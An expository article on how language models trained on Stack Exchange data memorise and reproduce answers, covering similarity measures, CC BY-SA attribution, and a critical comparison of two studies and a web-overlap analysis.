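# Language models trained on public question-and-answer archives: memorisation, repeated answers and licences

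## Question-and-answer archives, memorisation and open licences

A question-and-answer archive is a public store of people's questions and other people's answers to them. The best known is the Stack Exchange network, a group of websites on subjects from programming to gardening. Its largest site is Stack Overflow, where programmers have helped one another since 2008. *Large-Scale Analysis of Discussions by CS Educators Across the Stack Exchange Network* (2026) counted about 32.2 million questions and 47.7 million answers on the network's 169 sites in May 2024.

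Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on public question-and-answer archives. Contributors published their answers under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the author, but a model's reply does not usually name one. How much this matters depends partly on how often replies repeat one person's answer rather than put widely published information into new words, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

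### What a post contains

A page on Stack Overflow begins with one user's question. Other users write answers beneath it, and readers vote each answer up or down. The site shows upvotes minus downvotes as a score. The person who asked can mark one answer as "accepted" to show that it solved the problem. Each post carries its author's name and a link to the author's profile.

The "accepted" mark shows only that an answer worked for the asker, according to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* Some askers never return to accept one, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives. Most sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top, but Stack Overflow is one of the exceptions listed on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing itself. The accepted answer and the most popular answer can therefore be different texts, and a researcher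 who tests whether models repeat "the" answer has to choose between them.

The company behind the network has released its contents in bulk since 2009. The data dump has separate files for posts, users, votes, comments and edit history, according to Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014). Kamouyiaros's *The Raw Data* lists the fields of a post record, including the text, the score, the date, the ID of the accepted answer and the ID of the post's author. The author is identified by a numeric ID because user details are in a separate file. A developer who keeps only the text of each post therefore removes the credit to its author, perhaps unintentionally.

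Since July 2024, Stack Exchange has required a login to download its data dump and has asked downloaders to agree not to train language models on it, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. Volunteers still re-upload the dump. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is 91.6 GB.

### How posts enter a model's training

Training on a text works as follows. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training pushes down is

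$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the true next token a probability of 1 at every step, $L$ would be zero, and the model could reproduce the text from its opening. $L$ falls mostly because the model learns grammar, facts and programming syntax, which also help with other texts. Memorising the passage also lowers $L$, and the formula has no term that separates the two effects.

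Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens. Developers of commercial models do not always disclose their sources, so the documented cases are mostly open collections. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) described an 825 GiB collection that included 32 GiB from Stack Exchange, in 15.6 million documents. For each question, they kept up to three answers with at least three upvotes each, put "Q:" or "A:" before the text, and left out metadata, including author names. They also gave the better sources extra weight, so one full pass over the Pile goes through the Stack Exchange portion twice.

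*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collection built only from public-domain and openly licensed text. The collection combines each Stack Exchange question with all its answers and comments in a single document, with the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes.

Models can see the same posts again during mid-training, a shorter run on a smaller and cleaner mixture with which many developers now end pretraining. For OLMo 2, a family of open models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 2.48 million Stack Exchange documents, or 1.26 billion tokens, in this stage. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the filter required an accepted answer, at least three votes for the question and at least five for the answer. Roughly one answer in twenty passes, and these popular answers are also the ones people are most likely to have pasted elsewhere. *Scaling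 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports 0.56 billion tokens of Stack Exchange in the mid-training of a model called Steerling-8B, about 0.4% of that run.

Votes give the archive a further use. After pretraining, developers commonly train the model on prompts with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train a second model to score responses, and its scores steer the first. Stack Exchange supplies ready-made rankings for the scorer. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer the score

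$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + 1 \text{ if accepted}$$

and set the score to −1 where the votes were negative. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes gets 3 + 1 = 4, and an unaccepted one needs 22 upvotes to beat it. They drew two answers with different scores from each question, which yielded 5.8 million training pairs. Ranking alone transferred poorly to later tasks, so they added the next-token loss above, applied to the better answer of each pair. Even this route, then, trains a model to predict good answers word by word.

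Users never see text from a scorer, though, so what it memorises matters less for copying. Fine-tuning the model that writes the replies is a more direct route to copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) used *StackExchange Paired*, a public set of ranked answers, for fine-tuning, scoring and steering, all with LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. The set contains up to ten pairs of answers per question, and a well-rated answer can recur in several of them.

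### Why models memorise some passages

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training examples, as distinct from patterns that hold across many. Repetition is its best-supported cause. To test this, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab made two copies of a partly trained model from Pythia, an open model family released in 2023. They continued training both on the same data, but added a chosen passage at fixed intervals for one copy. That copy needed a fair number of repetitions before it could reproduce the passage exactly.

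Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, describes the same trend in finished models, which are more likely to have memorised a passage the more often it occurs in the data. They also memorise some passages that occur very few times. This need not conflict with the Stanford result because, as Carlini points out, these studies count exact copies, and a passage that occurs once by that count may have a million near-identical variants.

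Larger models also reproduce more of their training data. Carlini and co-authors found this when they compared models of different sizes trained on the same collection. To check whether the larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers ran the same test on models trained on other data, and those did not reproduce more as they grew. Carlini warns against reading the effect of size as a forecast, since developers may find ways to make smaller models just as useful. Longer prompts also bring out more text, and 500 words of the original context recover a passage much more readily than 50 do.

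The Stanford experiments suggest that distinctive wording makes a passage harder to memorise, although it is sometimes named as a further cause of memorisation. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens into nonsense, the better-trained versions of the model had more trouble memorising it. Passages to which the model already gave a high probability were easier to memorise. Distinctive wording does make memorisation easier to recognise. General skill can readily explain why a reply contains a loop that every programmer writes, but it is unlikely to explain a reply that contains one answerer's odd variable name and misspelt comment.

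Repetition also makes it hard to tell where a passage came from. Programmers paste popular answers into their own repositories, tutorial writers adapt them, and mirror sites republish whole pages. In 2014 Stack Overflow was already complaining about "content farms" that disguised their links back to the source. The Pile contains Stack Exchange, GitHub and a general crawl of the web, so the same snippet can enter it from three sources. A match between a model's reply and a Stack Overflow answer does not show which copy the model learned from, and the answer's author may have taken the line from a manual. Copies can also carry the wrong licence. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for redistributing a work under a licence that its owner never gave, and they left out several well-known datasets because of this risk.

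### Measuring how close a reply is to an answer

Verbatim reproduction is output that matches existing text character for character or token for token. Near-verbatim reproduction allows small edits, so the researcher has to state the similarity score above which a match counts. Both terms describe only the output, whereas generalisation describes how the model produced it, by applying a pattern learned from many examples. Output produced this way may still happen to match an existing text.

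A model can reproduce a passage without having trained on it. The Stanford researchers found that a Pythia model completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in a training document, although the sequence occurred only once in the data. The usual test would count this as memorisation, but an earlier version of the model, which had not yet trained on the document, produced the same words. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation. The practical remedy is to compare the model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but never trained on the passage.

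Closeness itself is easier to measure. Suppose someone asks how to remove duplicates from a list in the programming language Python, and an answer on Stack Overflow reads:

`Use list(dict.fromkeys(items)) to keep the order.`

A model, given the same question, produces:

`Use list(dict.fromkeys(words)) to keep the order.`

Each line has 49 characters. The *longest common substring* is the longest unbroken run of characters that both contain. Here it is everything up to the second opening bracket after `list`, 23 characters, or 47% of the line. *Edit similarity* starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Turning `items` into `words` takes four substitutions, since the final "s" stays. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting from one gives

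$$1 - \frac{4}{49} \approx 0.92$$

Renaming one variable here cuts the longest shared run to less than half of the line but barely changes the edit similarity. An edit-similarity threshold of 0.9 would catch this pair, which a search for shared runs of 30 characters would miss.

*BLEU*, which researchers at IBM devised in 2002 to grade machine translation, counts shared sequences of words. It takes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference text, multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. With words split at spaces, the shares in the example are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and BLEU is 0.54. If the software also splits at brackets and full stops, as tools for code tend to, the same two lines score 0.80, so a BLEU score is hard to interpret without knowing how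 the text was split.

Code is difficult for all three measures because two programs can look different but have the same structure. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, used edit similarity alongside a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores names. One short function that checks a list for repeated values matched a function in a public code collection that used different names throughout. The pair scored 79 out of 100 on text and 93 on structure. Another function appeared nearly word for word, but most of its lines were commented out, so they no longer ran. That pair scored 91 on text and 0 on structure.

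The researchers searched for the model solutions to two standard sets of programming exercises. For 12.2% of the solutions in one set, HumanEval, they found a perfect match, in text or in structure, in the GitHub portion of the Pile. Some of those matches may be copies of the exercises, and others may be the same few lines that programmers wrote independently. That is also the most likely explanation for the `dict.fromkeys` example, a standard idiom that appears all over the web. A high score is weak evidence of memorisation for a short snippet but would be strong evidence for forty lines of commented code.

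### What the licence requires and what copyright covers

Stack Exchange posts are licensed under versions of the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA). It lets anyone copy, share and adapt a work, including commercially, provided they credit the author when they share it and release any adapted version they share under the same licence. In 2014 Stack Overflow said it expected credit to include a visible sign that the text comes from Stack Exchange, a link to the original post, the authors' names, and links to their profile pages.

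The publisher of a dataset can meet the first condition by keeping the author fields. Meeting it for a model's output is much harder because tracing a prediction back to the training texts that influenced it is still a research problem, as Kandpal and colleagues note. Dataset builders also disagree about whether to use CC BY-SA text. Kandpal and colleagues count it as open and train on it. KL3M, another collection of permissible text, excludes it, which leaves almost entirely government documents.

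The licence conditions apply only where a use would otherwise need the author's permission. Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words or code that someone wrote, but not ideas, methods or facts. Article 9 of the TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, states this rule. For example, anyone may repeat without credit the fact that Python's `dict.fromkeys` drops duplicates and keeps the order. An answerer's three-paragraph explanation of why it works, with an example and a warning about older versions, is expression. A court might find nothing to protect in the one-line call itself, because there are so few ways to write it.

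Infringement also does not require an exact copy. Hartmann and colleagues, drawing on legal scholarship, list translations and retellings among the uses that may infringe. A loose paraphrase that follows a long answer example by example may therefore take protected expression, even if its similarity score is well below 0.92. A line can reach that score without being protected by copyright at all.

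## Two experiments on Stack Overflow questions and accepted answers

The most direct way to test whether a model repeats Stack Overflow answers is to ask it Stack Overflow questions and compare its replies with the accepted answers. A match alone is weak evidence of copying, because two competent programmers answering the same question will often write the same line. The experimenter also needs questions whose answers were not in the training data, to measure how much replies match when the model could not have memorised the answers.

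Two studies have made this kind of comparison, and their results seem to conflict. *Studying Memorization of Large Language Models Using Answers to Stack Overflow Questions* (Caspari, Trautsch et al., 2025) measured how much text the models' replies share with existing answers, and found that the amount did not depend on whether the model had seen the question in training. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan et al., 2026) graded the quality of the replies, and the grades were about one point out of ten lower on questions posted after the models' training ended.

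### The logic of a before-and-after comparison

Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so researchers who want unseen questions usually choose ones posted after a model's training cutoff. Nothing entered the training data after that date, so the model cannot have memorised the answers to these questions, although it may well have trained on the answers to older ones. If it does better on the older questions, or repeats more of their answers, memorisation is one possible reason.

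There are others. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{new}}$ be the model's average scores on the older and newer questions. The difference between them has two parts:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{old}} - \bar{s}_{\text{new}} = m + d$$

Here $m$ is the model's gain from training on the older answers, and $d$ is the difference it would have shown if it had trained on neither set. The experiment measures only the sum, $m + d$. If the newer questions are harder, $d$ is positive and looks like memorisation, but if they are easier, $d$ is negative and can hide memorisation.

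A question's date is also an imperfect guide to whether the model saw its answer. Some dataset builders leave out answers with few votes, so some older answers never reached the model. New questions often repeat ones asked years earlier, and the model may have seen the answer in the older thread. Both errors make the two groups more alike and so shrink $m$.

### Measuring shared text

Caspari and colleagues compared replies to questions that were in the pretraining data with replies to questions that were not. They calculated each reply's overlap with the accepted answer and with other texts they could find online. The wider search matters because popular answers have many copies and variants, and a reply that isn't derived from the accepted answer may still follow a tutorial line by line.

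They concluded that many replies are to some degree "collages of memorized content", and that this held for seen and unseen questions alike.

The model never trained on the answers to the unseen questions, so the matching pieces in those collages must have come from other pages or from the model's general skill. For example, a reply to a new question about reading a large file in Python might combine an import line that appears in thousands of repositories, a loop from the documentation and a sentence of advice that programmers have repeated for years. A reply to an older question on the same subject would draw on the same material, and training on that question's page would add little.

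This also makes "memorised" hard to interpret. The model may have put the matching words together from general patterns, as the Pythia model did with its medical abbreviations. The unseen questions show how often that happens, but only for the accepted answers, because other matching web text may have been in the training data.

Caspari and colleagues add that many of the matching snippets are common phrases or code and therefore not copyrightable. The average overlap is a poor guide to how often a model copies copyrighted material. But they also report clear evidence that copyright violation happens, and they consider it likely when people use language models at large scale. Courts would have to decide whether copying a short answer infringes copyright.

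An experiment that compares averages can miss rare cases of clear copying, which are the ones authors are most likely to object to. Suppose that one in a thousand replies to seen questions copied forty distinctive lines, and that no reply to an unseen question did. A sample of 500 seen questions would contain no such reply about 60% of the time ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$), and even one or two would barely change the average. But a service that answered a million seen questions a day would produce about a thousand copies in that time.

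The researchers also examined three conditions that could change how much text a model repeats, including the popularity of the programming language and the complexity of the prompt. Popular languages have more public code and more near-identical copies of each snippet, which should make both memorisation and chance matches more likely. A longer prompt can lead the model to repeat more memorised text when it contains the original context, but detailed instructions can also make the model more likely to write a reply that no existing page contains.

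The third condition was randomness in how the software running the model chooses each token. It can take the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives every correct token of a 100-token answer a probability of 99%, always taking the most likely token reproduces the answer every time. Random drawing reproduces it with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so an experimenter who asks once may see a slightly altered version and conclude that the model never stored the text. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random, and their users ask the same popular questions many times.

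### Grading answers about Java projects

Alebachew and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models understand whole software projects rather than isolated snippets. They started with 420 active Java projects on GitHub, each with at least 20 contributors and 1,000 commits. They searched Stack Overflow's April 2025 data dump for the projects' names and found 233,175 candidate questions. From those with an accepted answer, they drew a random sample for each project, and they dropped projects with fewer than seven questions. The resulting dataset, StackRepoQA, has 1,318 questions about 134 projects. In one question, a programmer who cannot insert data into a Cassandra database from a server built with the DropWizard framework asks what the error message means.

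Searching by name also picks up questions that mention a project only in passing. A developer with more than 15 years of Java experience read all 1,318 questions and marked 249 as unrelated to the project. The researchers kept these as a control group.

Costs limited the experiment to 482 questions about 49 projects. The researchers put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024 that their developers have since replaced. In the baseline condition, the models answered without tools or access to the project's code.

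The same two models then acted as judges. Each judge received the question, the accepted answer and a reply, and graded the reply from 1 to 10, considering correctness, completeness, faithfulness and conciseness. The researchers avoided BLEU and edit similarity because those measures reward shared wording and penalise a good paraphrase. This is sensible for grading answers, but it means a reply that copies the accepted answer can get the same high grade as one that makes the same point in new words.

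| Average score out of 10, without tools | Replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Replies by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge (project-related questions) | 5.88 | 6.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge (project-related questions) | 7.21 | 7.08 |
| Questions from before the cutoff | 6.59 | 6.97 |
| Questions from after the cutoff | 5.44 | 5.97 |

The researchers also split the questions by date, at 20 April 2024 for Claude and 1 June 2024 for GPT-4o. On the newer questions, Claude's average was 1.15 points lower and GPT-4o's was 1.00 lower. The p-values were 0.0009 and 0.0024, so differences this large would be rare if the date made no difference. Alebachew and colleagues conclude that much of the models' success on older questions comes from memorised Stack Overflow content.

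They support this with five replies that they describe as nearly verbatim:

- For Debezium, which streams changes out of databases, the model gave the exact expression for reading a field in JSONB, a database format for structured data.
- For JUnit4, a testing framework, it closely followed the accepted explanation of how to cover a method called `next()` with a test.
- For Ebean, a database library, it repeated the advice to replace the type `int` with `Integer`.
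- For OpenRouteService, a route planner, it gave almost the same solution as the accepted answer.
- For WireMock, which imitates web services during tests, it also repeated distinctive wording, including the phrase "Stateful Behaviour".

The researchers present these replies as examples and do not say how many of the 482 questions produced one. They also give no similarity scores, so readers cannot judge how close to verbatim the replies are by the measures used elsewhere. Their abstract nevertheless makes a claim about frequency, that high scores are "often" due to verbatim reproduction.

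Some of the examples also have a simple alternative explanation. Any experienced Java programmer would suggest switching from `int` to `Integer` when a database column may be empty, because an `int` cannot hold an empty value. The syntax for reading a JSONB field leaves little room for variation. WireMock's documentation calls the feature "Stateful Behaviour", so the model and the person who wrote the accepted answer may both have learned the phrase there. The JUnit4 explanation is more interesting because prose can vary much more than a type name, but its weight as evidence depends on how many consecutive words the two texts share.

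### Other reasons for lower scores on newer questions

The comparison by date probably rests on very few newer questions. Alebachew and colleagues do not report how many there were, but the averages allow an estimate. GPT-4o scored 6.93 on all project-related questions, 6.97 on those from before the cutoff and 5.97 on those from after it. If all three figures cover the same set of replies, the share of newer questions is

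$$\frac{6.97 - 6.93}{6.97 - 5.97} = 0.04$$

The same calculation for Claude also gives about 4%, or around twenty of the 482 questions, give or take a few for rounding. A small number is to be expected, since the data dump ends less than a year after the cutoffs and Stack Overflow has been collecting questions since 2008. If five of the twenty happened to be very hard and scored 2 instead of a typical 6, the average would fall by a full point.

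The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Their cutoffs are six weeks apart, so they faced almost the same newer questions, and a few hard ones would have lowered both averages. The other comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare two replies to the same question, while a comparison by date has to use different questions.

The cutoff for GPT-4o must also be wrong. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, so its training data cannot run to 1 June, and some questions in the "before" group were new to the model. An accepted answer can also be posted long after its question. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024) faced this problem in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, where they split questions at the release of ChatGPT. For the earlier group, they counted only answers posted before the release. Both problems put unseen answers in the "before" group, which would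 tend to make a real memorisation effect look smaller.

#### Changes in the questions

Newer questions may simply be harder. Many concern recent versions of a project, which appear less in any model's training data, whether or not the model memorises answers. Programmers who can get an easy answer from a chatbot also have less reason to post the question, which leaves the site with a larger share of questions that chatbots get wrong. Da Silva and colleagues counted 674,425 new questions on Stack Overflow in the five months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 578,115 in the five months after. The share with an accepted answer fell from about 32% to 27%. Those months were early in the decline, whereas the newer questions in StackRepoQA come from 2024 and 2025.

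Another set of Stack Overflow questions suggests that the date need not matter much. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 data science tasks built from Stack Overflow questions, 904 from before June 2024 and 96 from after. Across 16 models, the pass rate averaged 3.5% lower on the newer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With only 96 newer tasks, a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance could account for either change.

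Models from 2026 have probably trained on text from well after June 2024, so they may have seen both groups of questions. If so, their results mostly reflect $d$, the difference in difficulty, which seems to be small. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's results are better evidence about memorisation, because the model came out in 2023 and cannot have seen the newer questions. It passed 17.5% of the older tasks and 17.7% of the newer ones. Data science tasks may change over time in different ways from questions about Java projects, though, and the model passed so few tasks that memorisation cannot have added much to its score.

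#### The wording of the questions

Whether accuracy drops at a model's training cutoff also depends on how closely the questions follow its training text. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Test of Time* with two kinds of question made from mathematics and physics papers. For one kind, a language model turned theorems into multi-step problems. Eight models answered 1,643 of these, and their accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs.

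For the other kind, the researchers blanked out terms in the papers' abstracts and asked the models to fill them in. This time, accuracy fell after the cutoff. On one set of mathematics papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 45.1% to 41.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 48.1% to 42.9%. Three other models, tested on a separate set of 400 papers, had smaller drops of between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. Earlier researchers had reported a clear drop in performance after the cutoff on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known release dates. The drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions. Zhang and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. The source papers ranked among the most influential documents for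 the fill-in-the-blank questions but were much harder to find for the generated problems.

These results give some support to Alebachew and colleagues, who kept the original wording of every Stack Overflow question. A model that had trained on a thread would be most likely to recall it when given that wording. Without needing any new questions, a researcher could test whether recall caused the drop by rewriting the 482 questions, keeping their technical content the same, and measuring how much of the drop remains. The drop should shrink if it came from recall of the thread, and stay if the newer questions are harder.

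#### The judges

The choice of judge affected Claude's grades more than the cutoff did. Claude gave its own replies an average of 5.88, while GPT-4o gave them 7.21. A judge that is equally strict with old and new questions cannot create a drop at the cutoff, but these judges may have been stricter with new ones. They were the same 2024 models that wrote the replies, so their training data had the same gaps. A judge whose training data covered the software can recognise a valid solution that differs from the accepted answer. On newer questions, the judge may have only the accepted answer to go by and may mark such a solution down.

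The researchers checked the grades by having two software engineers grade 30 random replies. A model's grades agreed with the engineers' about as well as the engineers agreed with each other. But if only 4% of the questions were new, a random sample of 30 would include about one reply to a new question. The check therefore supports the grades for older questions but provides almost no evidence about whether the judges were fair to newer ones.

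#### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Alebachew and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on dates. Claude scored 6.54 on project-related questions when it answered from memory. It scored 6.11 when told to answer only from a map of how the project's parts connect and tools that search its files, and 6.95 when it could combine these with its own knowledge. The researchers take the drop to 6.11 as a sign that the model had memorised many of the question-and-answer pairs.

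However, the instruction covers far more than memorised answers. A model that follows it must also avoid using general knowledge of Java, databases and common error messages, all of which a human expert would use. Even a model that was never trained on Stack Overflow should therefore show a drop.

It is also doubtful that Claude relied only on the project files it could search, as instructed. The control group contains questions unrelated to that project, so a model using only those files should have failed nearly all of them, but Claude averaged 5.60. Either it kept using its own knowledge or the judging was generous to unhelpful replies, and in both cases the score is a poor measure of what the model can do without memory. The researchers note that they cannot guarantee full compliance.

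The tools themselves may have lowered the scores. GPT-4o averaged about 5.2 on project-related questions when it had the tools and was free to use its own knowledge, compared with 6.93 without tools. Irrelevant search results can distract a model from an answer it would otherwise have given. The size of Claude's drop is also uncertain, because the runs that tested each tool separately did not use both judges, as the other runs did. A score of 6.11 would be a gain over Claude's baseline of 5.88 with itself as judge, but a large drop from its baseline of 7.21 with GPT-4o as judge.

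The tools raised Claude's score from 6.59 to 7.00 on questions from before the cutoff, and from 5.44 to 5.68 on questions from after it. If Claude did worse on the newer questions mainly because it had no stored answers to them, access to the project's current code should have helped more with those questions, but it helped slightly less. The newer questions may have been harder in ways the code could not resolve, such as problems with a user's own configuration, or the search tools may have missed the relevant files. With around twenty questions, the difference may also be noise.

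### How quality can fall while overlap does not

The two experiments measured different things, so both results can be correct. Suppose someone asks why a program will not start, and the accepted answer is to change a setting with an obscure 25-character name. A model trained on the thread has memorised the name and explains it in its own words in a 1,500-character reply. The name makes up less than 2% of the reply, but it may raise the grade from 3 to 9. A model not trained on the thread writes a reply of the same length, with the same import lines and stock phrases, but recommends the wrong setting. The two replies get very different grades even though their overlap is almost the same.

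In this example, the better model retained a fact, not the answerer's wording. A lower grade after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model copies protected expression, even if memorisation causes the whole drop. It could be good evidence that the model depends on what people wrote on Stack Overflow, which matters to contributors for other reasons.

Overlap can also be high when quality is low. *E2E-SWE* (2026) is a test in which models write complete programs from a specification, each based on a public GitHub project. To check for memorisation, its authors cut the model's code and the original into every possible run of 12 consecutive tokens. If $G_{12}$ is the collection of runs from the generated code and $R_{12}$ the collection from the reference, the overlap is

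$$\frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

Three Anthropic models from 2026, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, each shared more than half of their runs with the original on 24 to 30 tasks, and more than three quarters on 8 to 13 tasks. Eight other models did not pass one half on any task, and the highest figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 23%. Heavy overlap did not reliably mean that the program worked. The spread between models is a reason not to assume that results from 2024 models hold for current ones, whether those results showed high or low overlap.

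Embeddings are a third way to compare a reply with an accepted answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. Da Silva and colleagues used this score to compare answers by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both models from 2023, with 768 accepted answers. GPT-3.5's answers were significantly closer to the accepted ones. A faithful paraphrase scores high, as does a copy, so this measure is closer to the judges' grades than to a count of shared text.

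The simplest explanation for the apparent conflict is that there may be no memorisation effect in StackRepoQA. If the newer questions were harder, models would get lower grades on them and still use as many stock phrases as before. The newer questions, estimated at twenty, are few enough to make this a real possibility. However, the drop in grades is large, and models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, do better on fill-in-the-blank questions when they have probably seen the exact text before.

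Researchers could settle much of this with existing replies, because Alebachew and colleagues have published the outputs of all their runs. Computing the longest common substring between each reply and its accepted answer would show how often they share long passages, where there are now only five examples. Comparing older questions with newer ones would show whether shared text falls along with the grades. Overlap with answers from after the cutoff would show how much text matches by chance. Researchers could then read the replies far above that level by hand and search for them elsewhere on the web, as Caspari and colleagues did and as Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, did for replies to ordinary prompts.

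Separating memorisation from difficulty requires another model. A later model trained on both the older and the newer questions can serve as a rough reference, because its drop mostly reflects $d$. If it scored 0.6 points lower on the newer questions, memorisation could account for about 0.4 points of GPT-4o's one-point drop. The later model would also be more capable overall, which may make hard questions easier for it, so the best choice is a model with a later cutoff but similar strength to GPT-4o. The comparison would need many more than twenty newer questions, and Stack Overflow users now post fewer each year.

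## How much ordinary replies overlap with text on the web

Aerni and colleagues measured how much of a chatbot's replies already exists word for word on the web when users make ordinary requests, such as for a tutorial or an explanation, and aren't trying to extract existing text. They searched a large collection of web text for every part of every reply, so they could find sources that a comparison with one accepted answer would miss.

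### The prompts and the search

The researchers used 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks. The prompts asked for creative writing (such as stories and satire), expository writing (such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles) or argumentative writing (such as reviews and essays). A thousand of the expository prompts were questions from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. No task was specifically about programming, but requests for technical tutorials often led to replies containing code.

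A match had to be at least 50 characters long, which is about nine English words. For each character $i$ of a reply, Aerni and colleagues found the longest run of text that includes it and also occurs in the web collection. If $L_i$ is the length of that run and the reply has $n$ characters, then

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[L_i \ge 50]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A 1,000-character reply with one match of 80 characters and another of 45 has an overlap rate of 8%. To avoid counting words that the model had merely repeated from the prompt, the researchers subtracted from each match the longest run it shared with the prompt.

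The models' training data was undisclosed, so the researchers instead searched 10 terabytes of public web text from before March 2022. Most of the models had training cutoffs between August 2023 and April 2024. If a model copied a page from early 2023, the search would find no source and the copy would be counted as original. The search would also miss text copied from books and private data, and one small edit in the middle of a copied sentence can leave two runs that are too short to count as matches.

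The overlap rate is a lower bound on how much text matches the training data, but not on how much was copied, because many 50-character runs are stock phrases. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people have written independently. This counts as much towards the rate as a GPT-4o fragment about the frequency of microwaves matching a natural frequency, which appears on only a handful of pages.

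### Average overlap by model and task

All the models were from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to a little over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Every Claude and Llama model was above 10%. The researchers also searched about 73,000 replies from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, most of them with older OpenAI models, and found similar rates.

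The task affected overlap more than the model did. Expository prompts produced between three and ten times as much overlap as creative ones, and overlap in encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the short stories written for Reddit prompts contained no match. Answers on Stack Overflow are expository, so the overall average probably understates the overlap for replies to programming questions.

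Random sampling of tokens made almost no difference. A 50-character run is only about 15 tokens long, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will reproduce the whole run 86% of the time.

To separate memorisation from chance, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about events before and after the models' cutoffs. Overlap with the web collection was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorisation probably explains part of this, but the collection has no articles about the later events. Articles about those events would match it less often even without memorisation, because the names and official phrases were not yet on the web. The test also used only 20 prompts of each kind.

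### What people write for the same prompts

People also repeat existing text, so the researchers collected human writing for three of the tasks: stories, answers from r/explainlikeimfive and film reviews. They used only texts posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median overlap for human writing was zero on all three tasks, while the models' medians reached 7.5%.

Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7%. The researchers read the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched the web, and found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other websites. If all 4,388 reviews count equally, these 135 account for only about three of the seven percentage points. The rest must come from partial copies and stock phrases in a minority of reviews.

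There is no human baseline for tutorials or encyclopedia articles, where the comparison would be most useful. People who write tutorials also paste in standard commands, so their text might overlap with the web far more than people's answers on Reddit do.

Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, estimated that programmers credit at most a quarter of the Java snippets they copy from Stack Overflow as the licence requires. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted to copying without attribution. Programmers who copy from the site can add the credit because they have seen the source page, but someone who gets the same lines from a chatbot usually doesn't know there is anyone to credit.

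### The longest matches

Long matches were rare. Almost every reply contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Aerni and colleagues list the longest match for each model:

| Model | Request | Characters | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Encyclopedia article on black holes | 1,170 | Prose |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Tutorial on setting up an Nginx server | 1,024 | Configuration file |
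| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Encyclopedia article on water | 833 | Prose |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | Tutorial on a program with windows and buttons | 699 each | Code |
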